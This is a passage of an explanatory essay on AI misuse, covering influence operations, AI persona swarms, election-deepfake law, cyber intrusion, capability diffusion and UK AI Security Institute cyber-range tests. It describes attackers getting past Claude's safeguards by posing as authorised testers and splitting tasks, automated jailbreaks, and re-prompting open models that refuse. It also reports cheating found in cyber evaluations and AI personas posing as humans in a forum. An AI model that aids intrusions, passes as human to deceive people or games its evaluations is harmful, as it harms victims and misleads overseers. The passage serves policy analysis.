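Most of these adverts are not influence operations, because the sponsors are not hiding who they are. It is also unclear how many votes AI changed. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reported ten days before the vote that the electoral effect was still unknown. Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. AI can make an advert for very little money, but distribution remains expensive, and campaigns paid $187 million to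 put such adverts in front of people.

### What state operators do with AI

OpenAI published its first detailed report on covert influence operations in May 2024, describing five run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. It rated them on Nimmo's "Breakout Scale", which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far material spreads beyond the operators' own accounts. None scored above 2. Bengio and colleagues also say that AI companies' investigations have found little evidence of people widely sharing such material.

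Legitimate Latin American news outlets ran fabricated stories from "Dark Clark", a Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026. However fluent the Spanish, an editor could have stopped a story by checking whether the research organisation behind it existed.

AI companies' reports are limited because each company sees only its own users. In 2025 the security firm Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, was running modified versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own machines, so no AI company could stop it by closing an account. That model family dated from 2024, which suggests that CopyCop's operators valued freedom from monitoring more than the latest abilities.

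### Swarms of AI personas

Older networks of automated accounts were easy to spot because they repeated the same text. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (preprint 2025; *Science*, January 2026), Daniel Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warn about a more sophisticated kind, the swarm, in which AI agents each have their own personality and memory but work towards a common goal. The agents could join an online community months before they push any message, test different arguments on its members, and drop the arguments that fail.

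A swarm can influence people without winning an argument. If 50 apparently unconnected members of a local forum say that a candidate is finished, others may conclude that everyone thinks so, which the paper calls a false consensus. A swarm also removes part of the problem that Velez and colleagues found, because its agents join political discussions that people are already having.

A 2025 experiment on Reddit showed that AI personas can pass as human in an online forum. Over several months, University of Zurich researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a forum where people invite others to change their views. The researchers told the moderators afterwards, and the forum's users learned of the experiment only when the moderators made it public. The choice of forum made persuasion unusually easy, but it did not make it easier for the personas to go unnoticed.

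Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier gave the best-known argument against such fears in 2023, in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They thought that using AI to produce more misinformation would have little effect, because people already have access to far more of it than they read. Most people get their news from mainstream sources, and the minority who seek out false stories can find plenty. They thought better quality would also make little difference, since crude fakes already convince those who want to believe them. They also doubted that personalised messages would work much better than generic ones.

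Later evidence supports them on the difficulty of getting attention and on personalisation, which added less than half a point in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. But they were writing mainly about content that people read or watch, and conversation turned out to be considerably more persuasive. Simon's view seems to have shifted somewhat. In September 2026 he published an article called *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*.

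Swarms are the best reason to think frontier research could make influence operations worse. A model from 2024 can write a convincing comment, but keeping hundreds of personas consistent for months, without one giving the others away, requires reliability over long tasks, which developers are now working to improve. Slower research would delay operators if they lack that ability, but would make little difference if they mainly lack accounts and an audience. Schroeder and colleagues describe a danger that could develop, not a series of cases, so it remains unclear which of these limits operators.

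### Which defences depend on the attacker's model

A platform that discovers a network of fake accounts can remove all of them, whichever model wrote the posts. Investigators look for accounts that post identical text, share IP addresses or phone numbers, or were opened in batches. A language model can remove the first clue by wording every post differently. The other clues come from how operators obtain and run their accounts, so better writing doesn't hide them. Swarms of AI personas would make removal harder if each persona also kept its own hours and habits. Removal also depends on platforms choosing to look for these networks, and they now get less help from the US government, which has closed several units that tracked foreign influence.

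Provenance marking attaches a record of where a picture, video or recording came from. Developers can watermark everything their models produce, but Bengio and colleagues note that skilled people can remove the watermark, especially with open-weight models. Software that detects traces of AI has trouble keeping up. One study found that deepfake detectors performed about 50% worse on real-world fakes than on standard test sets.

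Marking authentic material is more robust, because a camera can add a digital signature when it takes a picture, and a better image generator does not help a forger copy that signature. A news agency could therefore prove that its photographs are real. The method won't expose many fakes until most cameras use it, because for now a missing signature usually means only that the camera doesn't add one.

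A more basic weakness of disclosure is that AI can persuade people who know they are talking to an AI, as it did in both Lin's and Hackenburg's experiments. Bengio and colleagues say that labelling content as AI-generated has not proven effective at reducing manipulation. A label still tells viewers that an event in a video never happened, which is worth knowing even if it doesn't change their politics. There is no federal disclosure rule, and Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, attribute the lack of disclosure in many of the 2026 adverts to a patchwork of state laws.

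The evidence on media literacy is mixed. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence that education reduces manipulation, and people who know a lot about AI are as easy to deceive as anyone else. In a 2026 experiment, however, Reed Orchinik and David Rand found that a brief lesson in AI literacy helps protect people against political persuasion by AI. Such a lesson costs little, but it can only help people who realise they may be dealing with a machine.

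Velez and colleagues suggest a different check for chatbots that millions of people use, in which outsiders regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and watch for answers that become more political. A company can't easily hide persuasion from such an audit, because the persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes.

### Why the law can do less than it does against fraud

Fraud is illegal whatever words the criminal uses, because the law punishes taking someone's money by deceit. US law treats political falsehood differently. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and held that a false statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. Much propaganda consists of opinions, selected facts and exaggeration rather than falsehoods, and citizens may lawfully publish all of these.

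California's attempt to ban election deepfakes failed in court. In September 2024 the state enacted two laws, one against distributing materially deceptive election content and another requiring large platforms to block or label it. They were challenged by Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her campaign. In August 2025 a federal judge, John Mendez, struck down the first law for violating the First Amendment. He had already ruled against the second because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

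The first law allowed labeled parody, but the required label would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. A small, neutral label might survive a legal challenge more easily. The EU has more room to impose labeling requirements. Its AI Act requires people who make deepfakes with AI to disclose this, with a lighter duty for satire and art.

American laws on deceptive messages are easier to defend in court when they regulate how somebody spreads a message, or lies about voting procedures. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, $6 million for falsifying the caller's number. A jury acquitted him of criminal charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The fine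 didn't depend on how good the imitation was, so the same rule would apply to a caller with a much better model.

A government can also act against a foreign agency for concealing its identity, without deciding whether the agency's stories are true. But once a citizen sincerely repeats one of those stories, the post is ordinary political speech, and no rule on the use of AI could remove it without censoring that person. A limit on frontier research would not have prevented the story either, because a model from 2024 or a human writer could have produced it.

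## Cyber intrusion and whether attackers or defenders gain more

Unlike a fraudster or a propagandist, an intruder may not need anyone else's cooperation. Software makers and the staff who run the network are usually best placed to stop an intrusion. Both sides can use AI, so the strong claim depends heavily on whether AI helps these defenders at least as much as it helps attackers.

### The stages of an intrusion

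An attacker starts by finding a weakness. This may be a software flaw nobody has noticed before, a known flaw the victim has not repaired, or a setup mistake, such as leaving an old account open. The attacker uses the weakness to get in, then spreads to machines that hold more valuable data or control more of the network. The last stage is theft or disruption, as in a ransomware attack, where criminals scramble the victim's files and demand money to restore them.

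Defenders have matching work at each stage:

| Stage | What defenders do | How AI can help them |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness | Find it first and install a patch, an update that repairs it | Search code for flaws and draft repairs |
| Getting in | Keep systems off the public internet and require more than a password | Test the network continually for ways in |
| Spreading | Notice unusual activity and disconnect the affected machines | Watch far more activity than staff could |
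| Theft or disruption | Restore files from backups and warn the people affected | Work out what the intruder reached |

Some defensive work hardly depends on which AI model the attacker uses. A hospital with good backups can restore its records after a ransomware attack however the criminals got in, though it can't make stolen records private again. The race to find and repair weaknesses depends much more on the model, because a better one can help either side.

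### The argument that defenders gain

In his 2023 statement to the Senate, Ng argued that if AI makes vulnerabilities easier to expose, "the advantage lies with the defender". His example was open-source software, whose code anyone can read. He said some of it is among the most secure software in the world because people find its flaws and repair them quickly.

A flaw is useful to an attacker only while it remains unrepaired, and one repair can protect everyone who installs it. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws that today's best model can find. If the maker runs that model before selling the program and repairs all 100, an attacker with the same model finds nothing. But if next year's model can find 40 more, the maker has to find and repair them before an attacker exploits them. Ng's argument is therefore strongest when software makers get each new model before attackers do.

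Ng recognised that attackers and defenders might have unequal tools. He gave the example of a state that uses advanced AI against a regional bank and finds flaws the bank cannot. He proposed investing in AI-enabled defences and having the government spread good security practice quickly.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan support the same conclusion with history. Besides fuzzers, they cite symbolic execution engines, which work out what inputs would make a program follow each possible path through its code. Both kinds of tool were freely available to attackers too, but they became mainly defensive because defenders paid for much of the tools' development and had better access to the systems they tested. A software maker can run such a tool on the source code of every new version, while an outsider often has only the finished program.

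The older tools, however, did less of the attacker's work. A fuzzer could make a program crash, but an expert then had to turn the crash into a working attack and use it to break in. An AI agent can do much of that work too, so the precedent is better evidence about finding flaws than about exploiting them.

Defenders are finding more flaws. The project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on many of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand in a single month. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave that figure in November 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The British government also tested frontier models on its own networks. It planned a four-week pilot, then extended it to live systems, where the models found hundreds of potential problems,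 some of them critical.

The NCSC expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage" because they own the network, can monitor and change it, and can decide what behaviour is acceptable on it. It adds that this advantage "is not a given" and would take investment to realise.

### Why repairs come late

A patch protects only the organisations that install it. The NCSC found that even hackers linked to foreign states often get in through flaws that already have a patch. Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who can study the change to find the flaw in the old version.

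Organisations delay patches for understandable reasons. A hospital can't easily switch off a system that its wards are using, and it has to check that an update won't break other software. Some of its equipment may be so old that the maker no longer issues patches. Horne blamed decades of "doing tech on the cheap", in which organisations kept obsolete systems running instead of upgrading them.

AI can speed up some of this work, but in the NCSC post *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026), David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that defenders can't use AI agents as freely as attackers can. Martin explains that an attacker's agent gets a clear signal when a break-in works, so it can keep trying until one does. A defender's agent rarely gets a clear signal that a network has become safe. It also works on live systems, where a faulty patch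 or a badly chosen rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. An attacker loses very little when an attack fails, but a failed defence may shut down the business. Chismon concluded that a person still has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

Outages disrupted Microsoft platforms and several US federal agencies in the autumn. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that they appeared to result partly from widespread patching of flaws that AI had found. Officials blamed most of the disruption on technical problems rather than attacks, according to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. Faster patching can therefore cause disruption, even at organisations with plenty of staff.

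Schools, small hospitals and local utilities often have few or no security staff. Kapoor and Narayanan want them to have the AI-assisted testing that technology companies already use, and call programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing important but insufficient. Hiring outside help may not fix this quickly either. By December some security companies were turning away clients because they could not keep up with the rise in attacks, though others disputed how serious the shortage was (Kobie, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, 2026).

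Another approach is for companies to sell software with fewer flaws, so that the hospital has less to repair. The NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse wrote in 2025 that engineers already know how to build secure products but that companies have too little commercial incentive to do it. The British government now plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that their insecure products cause. Like the rule that makes banks refund fraud victims, this would put the cost on a business that can do something about the problem.

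### Time to patch and time to exploit

A simple formula shows what happens when AI speeds up each side:

**exposure = time to patch − time to exploit**

Time to patch is how long an organisation takes to install a patch after the software maker publishes it. Time to exploit is how long attackers take, starting from the same day, to develop a working attack. The organisation's exposure is its time to patch minus the time to exploit, or zero if the result is negative, because it patched in time. The numbers here are illustrative.

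| Situation | Time to exploit | Well-run firm | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30 days | Patches in 14 days, exposed for 0 | Patches in 90 days, exposed for 60 |
| AI helps only attackers | 2 days | Patches in 14 days, exposed for 12 | Patches in 90 days, exposed for 88 |
| AI helps both sides | 2 days | Patches in 1 day, exposed for 0 | Patches in 60 days, exposed for 58 |

The firm can be safe again by patching within a day. The hospital patches a month sooner than it used to but ends up only two days better off than before AI. Ng's argument fits the firm well, but the hospital benefits little unless someone helps it patch much faster.

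Once attackers need only two days to produce an attack, a model that did it instantly would add just two days of exposure. A better model could do far more damage by finding flaws the software maker doesn't know about, because attackers could start before a patch existed. If they started 40 days early, the hospital in the second row would be exposed for 130 days, and a firm that patched within a day would be exposed for 41. The firm would have no patch to install for the first 40 days, so it would have to rely on detecting intruders or limiting what they could reach.

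An exposed organisation is also harmed only if somebody attacks it. Suppose each day of exposure carries a 1% chance of a successful attack. Over 60 days, the hospital's chance of a break-in through that flaw is 45%. If faster attacks lengthen its exposure to 88 days, the chance rises to 59%. If attackers are no faster but use cheap agents to try many more targets, and this triples the daily chance, the chance over the same 60 days rises to 84%. Cheap attacks can therefore matter more than fast ones for an organisation that patches slowly, and attackers don't need the newest model to make attacks cheap.

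The number of patches matters as well. The Record reports that Whitehouse has warned of a "patch wave", in which AI exposes years' worth of hidden flaws in quick succession and everyone has to install the fixes at once. If a hospital's staff can install 20 patches a month and 25 arrive each month, they will have 60 waiting after a year, or three months' work. Better bug-finding could then leave the hospital less safe for a time, even if only honest researchers were finding the flaws.

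### A spying campaign run largely by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-known early case of an AI agent carrying out intrusions. In September 2025, the company noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and attributed it with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

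Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets and approved a few major steps, such as what data to take. To get round the model's safeguards, they posed as a security firm doing authorised tests and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. They were exploiting a problem that Anderljung and Hazell had pointed out in 2023, which is that such requests are hard to judge.

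Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. A more reliable model would have required less checking. The attackers relied mainly on standard, publicly available hacking tools, which suggests that Claude mainly contributed labour rather than new techniques.

Anthropic closed the accounts and notified the affected organisations. It could do so because the model ran on its own computers. The case therefore supports the premise that someone can intervene at the point of use, but some break-ins had already succeeded, and no company can monitor an open-weight model in this way. The evidence comes from Anthropic itself, and some security researchers complained that the company did not publish the technical details they needed to check it.

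### The attacks of autumn 2026

Warnings grew more urgent in summer 2026. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, expected AI to transform both attack and defence within months. On 27 August the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft joined dozens of others in warning, in an open letter, of a "limited window" to strengthen defences (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, 2026). They said attackers might soon turn the companies' technology against targets from hospitals to technology firms.

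The letter's more than 100 signatories clearly endorsed the weak claim, that defences can and should go ahead now. The image of a closing window fits the strong claim less well, because it implies that organisations will become harder to defend as more attackers get stronger models. Defences that are adequate today may not remain so.

In late September, Martin reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that attacks had not risen comparably. On 24 November, however, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attacks had probably begun to increase before the figures showed it, which is a reason not to treat a few quiet weeks as proof that defenders are ahead.

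The NCSC's account, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), attributed the attacks to "agentic offensive frameworks". Security testers built this scaffolding to let a model probe a network largely by itself, and attackers have adopted it. Martin reports that attackers combined it with cheap open models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. The agents searched more thoroughly than people working without such tools and learned immediately from failed attempts. An NCSC assessment had predicted that by 2027 AI tools would increase the number of attacks on systems without up-to-date patches.

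The most widely used framework was Artex, which attackers reportedly also used against the European Commission. *FBI warning* (2026), an FBI alert reprinted by the local news site JC Post, says some intrusions using Artex went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. People with little technical skill could attack several targets at once. In one campaign, criminals took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Artex's developer removed the code from its public page in October, but copies and a commercial version continued to circulate. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet.

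Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November that attackers were getting good results from older open models whose safeguards were easy to overcome. Johnson reports that in one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker only named the target and asked the agent to find a way in. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a well-known type of database flaw. A limit on frontier research imposed that autumn would not have taken the older models away from attackers.

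Reported breaches rose most sharply in Japan. According to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access to personal data from 1 to 16 October, or about 52 a day. It received 303 in all of September, about 10 a day, and 1,256 in the whole previous financial year. The breaches reported since April add up to about 260 million people, roughly twice Japan's population, because many people appear in more than one breach.

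Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says that AI tools powered many of the attacks, but the regulator's totals don't separate those from the rest. The totals also count reports, and one break-in can produce several. A private survey found a surge in breaches through outside services such as email distribution platforms (Tuoi Tre News, *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan*, 2026). If such a service has 50 corporate clients, one breach could lead to 50 reports. The rise is still large enough to matter, but the number of separate attacks may have grown less than fivefold.

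A further FBI warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), said on 5 December that largely automated campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI. The FBI named no victims and announced no arrests, Skinner notes, so outsiders can't judge how much damage the campaigns did. Earlier that week, the US government's cybersecurity agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

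According to the FBI, attackers in these cases often gain control by exploiting several small mistakes in how an organisation has set up its systems. A security team that repairs only the most serious individual flaws could miss such a combination. The FBI therefore advises organisations to start with the flaws that could lead an attacker to their most important systems. It also advises them to cut off stolen accounts and affected machines automatically, and have staff review the decision afterwards.

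That advice seems to conflict with Chismon's view that automated defence isn't ready to be relied on. The risk of automating an action depends largely on how easily staff can undo it. They can restore a wrongly blocked employee account in minutes, but wrongly disconnecting an intensive care unit's computers could harm patients before anyone reviewed the decision. The NCSC itself advises defenders to consider reversibility and impact before they automate an action, so the two agencies may disagree less than they appear to.

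### The PHP emergency

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency patches for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Ng had predicted that AI would expose weaknesses like these and that the people responsible would repair them.

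However, word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to build a working attack before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites, as TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes, accepting a small disruption to avoid a potentially much larger one.

By 26 October, attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable as decoys, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The feared catastrophe had not happened in the first five days. That is a success for the defenders, but five days is too short to show what happened to sites that took months to patch.

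The case also supports both sides of the argument about restricting frontier research. Capable models helped honest researchers find two dangerous flaws in software that much of the web depends on. If criminals had found them first, the time to exploit would have been negative, meaning that attacks would have begun before website owners had a patch to install. The outcome depended on who looked first with a good enough model, and on large organisations being able to react within hours. Small businesses with unmaintained websites lacked the staff and the warning that the BBC had.

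### How much good practice can prevent

In its November post, the NCSC said that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. None of the weaknesses were new, and the agents probed so rapidly that they were easy to detect. This is strong evidence that those attacks could have been countered without restricting frontier AI research. If the victims had installed available patches, removed forgotten accounts and monitored their networks properly, limiting research would have prevented little further harm.

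But the NCSC can assess only the attacks that somebody notices, and noisy attacks are the easiest to notice. It warned that future frameworks might be designed for stealth. Johnson also reports that attackers increasingly build new malware for each target, which weakens the common defence of recognising malware from earlier attacks.

What counts as good practice also changes as attackers improve. Patching within 14 days was enough for the firm in the first row of the table but left it exposed for 12 days in the second. The NCSC's claim that good practice prevents nearly all attacks could therefore stay true while good practice became steadily more expensive. A school with one part-time technician might be able to patch within a month but not within a few hours. If the necessary defences cost more than such a school could reasonably pay, a limit that slowed attackers' progress might prevent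 some harm.

A week after its reassuring assessment, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warned that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The UK AI Security Institute had just reported that two OpenAI models could take over its hardest simulated network. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC called this "a significant step up" and advised organisations to put fewer systems on the internet and patch within hours.

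The two posts are compatible because the November one described attacks with cheap models that criminals already had, while the December one concerned frontier models. Good practice may still stop attackers who get frontier models, but the autumn's attacks can't show that it will. A real intrusion in which an AI agent got through a fully patched and closely watched network would be strong evidence that good practice won't stop them. But the weaknesses the NCSC and the FBI described that autumn were ones defenders already knew how to fix.

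## How frontier capabilities reach ordinary attackers, and what limiting access does

In the attacks of autumn 2026, criminals got good results from cheap open-weight models, some well behind the frontier. No limit on frontier research could have taken those models away, which seems to favour the strong claim. But the capabilities of cheap models were once new and expensive. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, hacks about as well as the best closed models of the previous winter.

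Critics of the strong claim therefore argue that the results of frontier research later become common tools. If they are right, the harm in 2027 depends partly on what companies are training in 2026. How much this matters depends on how fast capabilities spread, and on whether anyone can slow that spread without stopping the research.

### Six ways out of the laboratory

The easiest way to use a leading model is to open an account. The developer can then filter requests and ban abusers, but attackers can lie about their purpose, as the group that used Claude Code in 2025 did, or look for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a February 2026 method that automatically generates jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. The institute, a British government body, tests leading models for such weaknesses so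 that developers can repair them.

Attackers can also buy access from other criminals, who sell stolen API keys (the codes that let a customer's software use a model), ready-made jailbreaks and models built for crime, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). A stolen key makes an attacker look like a paying customer until the developer notices the misuse.

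Attackers using open-weight models need neither an account nor a key, and the remaining safeguards are seldom much of an obstacle. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, testers just asked again, according to the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe expects criminals to start running open models for one another as a paid service, which would spare customers from needing their own chips.

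The capabilities of closed models can also spread through distillation, in which a company trains its own model on many answers collected from a leading closed model, without access to that model's weights. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but if the company publishes it, everyone gains access to some of the original's capabilities. The original's developer has trouble preventing this because a customer collecting answers for training can look much like any other heavy user.

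Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once, even if the developer never meant to release it. Intelligence agencies are the most likely to succeed, and they have good reason not to share what they steal. Theft is therefore more of a concern for espionage than for fraud, unless the weights leak or the thief posts them online.

Better tools can make an old model more dangerous without further training. In June 2026, one researcher told Axios that most attackers still lacked the skill to use AI at scale. By autumn, frameworks such as Artex were supplying some of that skill.

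Such preparation can cost more than $100,000, the amount that *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports spending on experiments with GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. Once everything was set up, the model could turn newly published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before the fixes reached users. It succeeded against all six versions tested. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about the same spending. The $100,000 is a one-off cost, so if one group shared its tools, later attackers would not have to pay it.

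### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes between policies that target the frontier, meaning the most capable systems at the time, and policies that target a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack the US power grid. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so a government can find the few companies that can afford it. But once somebody reaches a given capability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Toner says the hardware required often shrinks from a world-class computing cluster to one gaming chip in only a couple of years.

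Most misuse requires a fixed level of capability. Someone attacking a hospital needs a model good enough to break into that hospital, even if far better models exist. Limiting frontier research can postpone abilities that no model has reached yet, but it would not stop older ones from getting cheaper.

A simple formula estimates how long an ability stays out of someone's reach:

**years until affordable = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(r)**

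C is what the first developer paid, B is the other person's budget, r is the factor by which the cost of matching the ability falls each year, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula gives the number of times C must be divided by r to reach B. If the first developer paid $100 million and an attacker has $10,000, the cost has to fall 10,000-fold, which takes four years if it falls tenfold each year and two years if it falls a hundredfold. These numbers and those in the table, where C is also $100 million, are illustrative.

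| Yearly fall in cost | Attacker with $10,000 | Gang with $1 million | Company with $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | 8 years | 4 years | 1 year |
| 10-fold | 4 years | 2 years | 6 months |
| 100-fold | 2 years | 1 year | 3 months |

The slowest rate comes from the GPT-3 example in Bernardi and colleagues, where the cost fell tenfold in two years. At that rate a lone attacker would wait eight years, long enough for a hospital to replace most of its computers.

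But the attacker doesn't have to pay for the training. If the cost falls tenfold each year, a company with $30 million can match the original model after about six months. If it then publishes the weights, the attacker gets the capability three and a half years sooner than the formula predicts for a budget of $10,000. How soon ordinary criminals get a capability therefore depends mainly on how much the richest developer willing to publish its weights can spend.

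After that, the attacker pays only to run the model. The AI Security Institute let several models generate and read up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) while attacking a simulated network. At list prices, a full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but V4-Pro made less progress than the others. On shorter tasks that both V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

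### The adaptation buffer

During the adaptation buffer, before a frontier capability becomes widely available, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner wants them to use that time to prepare, and much of the work needs no AI. Defenders might train the staff of power and water companies, build the newest models into ordinary security software, and plan how to recover from a major attack.

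People can lengthen the buffer by delaying a capability's wide availability, for instance by keeping new models private for a while. They can also recognise the capability sooner, by testing models before release or forecasting what the next ones will do. Toner supports both approaches and objects only to treating delay as though it could last forever.

Toner does not promise that the buffer will be long enough. Several new threats might arrive together, or a new technique might suddenly make widely available models much better at hacking. Utilities might also find it very hard to change how they work. Her argument covers only misuse, because she is less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

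### How well models attack simulated networks

The AI Security Institute's tests are among the best public evidence of when a buffer begins. For its harder tests, the institute builds a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to take over without human help.

Before April 2025, no model could complete the AI Security Institute's expert-level exercises, each of which tests a single hacking skill. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step test attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers gave the model access to the network at the start, and nobody was defending the network.

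| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Spring | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Spring | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy, a hardened company network | No successes |
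| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 completed runs; median 42.6 hours and $429 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | All 12 runs; median 15.4 hours and $168 |

The spring results for GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With only ten attempts, the rise from three successes to six could be due to chance. The completion of the industrial network is better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed it before.

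The institute designed Zero Energy to be much harder. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but the institute says in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it planted none in this one, so the models found ways in that its staff hadn't intended. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do before in its ranges. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

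The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also turned off the safeguards that protect the public version. A real company's security team might notice an intruder during 15 hours of activity and disconnect the affected machines.

Twelve successes in twelve runs show that the model is reliable on this network. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row less than 5% of the time. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how the model would do on others. The institute also said in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some scores may reflect shortcuts that wouldn't exist on a real network.

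The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said his staff had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it, but its successor solved it in every completed run, so defenders got no warning from partial successes. If abilities often appear this suddenly, forecasting will lengthen the buffer less than Toner hopes.

The institute's other measure, which rises more smoothly, is the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long a human expert would need. In February 2026, the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, rather than every eight as it had estimated earlier (Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). If that rate holds, models will be able to complete tasks about six times as long after a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded this trend.

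The institute thinks these gains increasingly come from general progress in programming and autonomy rather than from training models to hack, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. That makes it hard to limit hacking ability separately. A developer could leave hacking exercises out of the training and still produce a model that is good at hacking, because finding and fixing bugs is part of ordinary programming.

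### How far behind are open-weight models?

Several groups have estimated how long it takes for a frontier capability to appear in a model that anyone can download. They generally take an open-weight model and find when a closed model first did as well. The AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, ran their own tests on GLM-5.2. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI has a broader index of general ability, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used another general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can finish.

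| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best available since January | General | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Open models as a group | Length of task | 4.4 months |
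| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | General | 3 months |
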